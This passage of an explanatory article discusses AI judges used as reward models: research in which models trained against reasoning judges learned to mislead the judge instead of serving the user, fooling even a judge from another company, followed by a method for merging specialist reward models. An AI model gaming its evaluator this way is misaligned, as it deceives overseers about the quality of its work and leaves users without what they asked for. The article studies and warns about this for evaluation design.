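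Some of the smaller judges gave only a score. Each model trained against one of them eventually got almost the maximum score from that judge, while its scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. In these runs, a second judge's scores would have shown that something was wrong.

The other judges had learned from the reference judge's reasoning, and they wrote out their own before giving a score. Models trained against these judges also scored highly with the reference judge. But when the researchers read the best-scoring model's responses, they found that it had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what the user asked. It used the same strategy throughout the 100 examples they inspected. The reference judge still missed the pattern after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it.

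The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. GPT-4.1 preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's in about 90% of comparisons. The same output can therefore mislead both the judge used in training and a reviewer from another company.

The judges' agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of responses didn't predict these training results. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only scores reached 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned reached 85.9. Training against the first produced responses that the reference judge marked down, while training against the second produced responses that deceived it into giving high scores. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also used a model as its standard, but found the opposite about judges that reason. A high score from a model used as the standard can mean that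 a response is better or that it deceives the model more successfully.

Honor's second loop trains the specialist on the reviewer's rulings, much as Liu and colleagues trained small judges on the reference judge's scores. When they trained the judges without the reference judge's written reasoning, models trained with those judges scored well only with their own judge and got low scores from the reference judge. This suggests that the more closely a specialist learns to reason like its reviewer, the more likely the same outputs are to fool both.

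Honor's agent was under much less pressure to find such weaknesses. It imitated selected actions over two rounds, whereas Liu and colleagues trained their models directly on the judge's score for up to 1,200 steps. It is also harder to persuade a judge by tapping and typing than by writing free text. Developers who train for more rounds, or who use reinforcement learning on the reviewer's score, should have people read some of the best-rated cases after each round. A sudden jump in scores is another reason to read them. In the Yale and Meta experiments, the reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply.

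### Merging the specialists into one model

Honor's second loop gradually passes the general model's judgement to the specialist. Developers can also do the reverse. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) transfers what several specialists have learned to one general reward model, which then judges without them.

They first train three specialists from the same base model, to judge answers in mathematics, code and safety. Each learns separately because training one model on all three by reinforcement learning tends to improve one skill at the expense of another. The model that will become the general judge (the student) then writes its own judgements, and the specialist for that domain evaluates them word by word. For each token, the learning signal is

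a = ln(q) − ln(p),

where q is the probability that the specialist gives to the token and p is the probability that the student gives to it. If the student wrote "incorrect" with a probability of 20% and the specialist would have done so with 60%, the signal is ln(3), or about +1.1, and the student becomes more likely to write it. The student thus gets guidance on every part of its reasoning, where ordinary reinforcement learning would tell it only whether the final verdict was right.

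Judgements about mathematics are long and made up 63% of the tokens, so Su and colleagues gave code and safety more weight. Without the extra weight, accuracy was 3.4 points lower on code and 2.5 points lower on safety.

The table shows the results with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the base. The figures are percentages of answer pairs judged correctly, and each specialist is tested only in its own domain:

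| | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 65.5 |
| Specialists | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 79.1 |
| Merged model | 86.0 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

The merged model did about as well as the three specialists together, better on safety and slightly worse in the other two domains. With a Qwen model as the base, its overall score was 0.4 to 4.7 points below the specialists' on all four main benchmarks, although Su and colleagues describe a "teacher-surpassing" effect. The merged model still beat a model trained on all three domains at once by 1.5 to 11.5 points on the same benchmarks. Merging looks like a good way to build one broad judge, even if it rarely improves on the specialists.

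A merged model has practical advantages over a specialist paired with a reviewer. It needs only one call per judgement, nobody has to choose a specialist for each case, and no reviewer can wrongly overrule it.

When specialists are merged into one student model, no specialist can catch another's errors. If the mathematics specialist has learned to accept a faulty kind of proof, the student learns to accept it too, and the other specialists never see those judgements. In use, the merged model gives a single verdict, so there is no disagreement to prompt a closer look. For example, the safety specialist can't flag an answer that the merged model has approved as good code.

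Developers could keep the old specialists and compare their verdicts with the merged model's. This would reveal where the merging failed, but probably not the specialists' own mistakes, since the merged model started from the same model as the specialists and learned to imitate them. To find those mistakes, developers need labels from people, tests that run the code, or a reviewer that took no part in the training.
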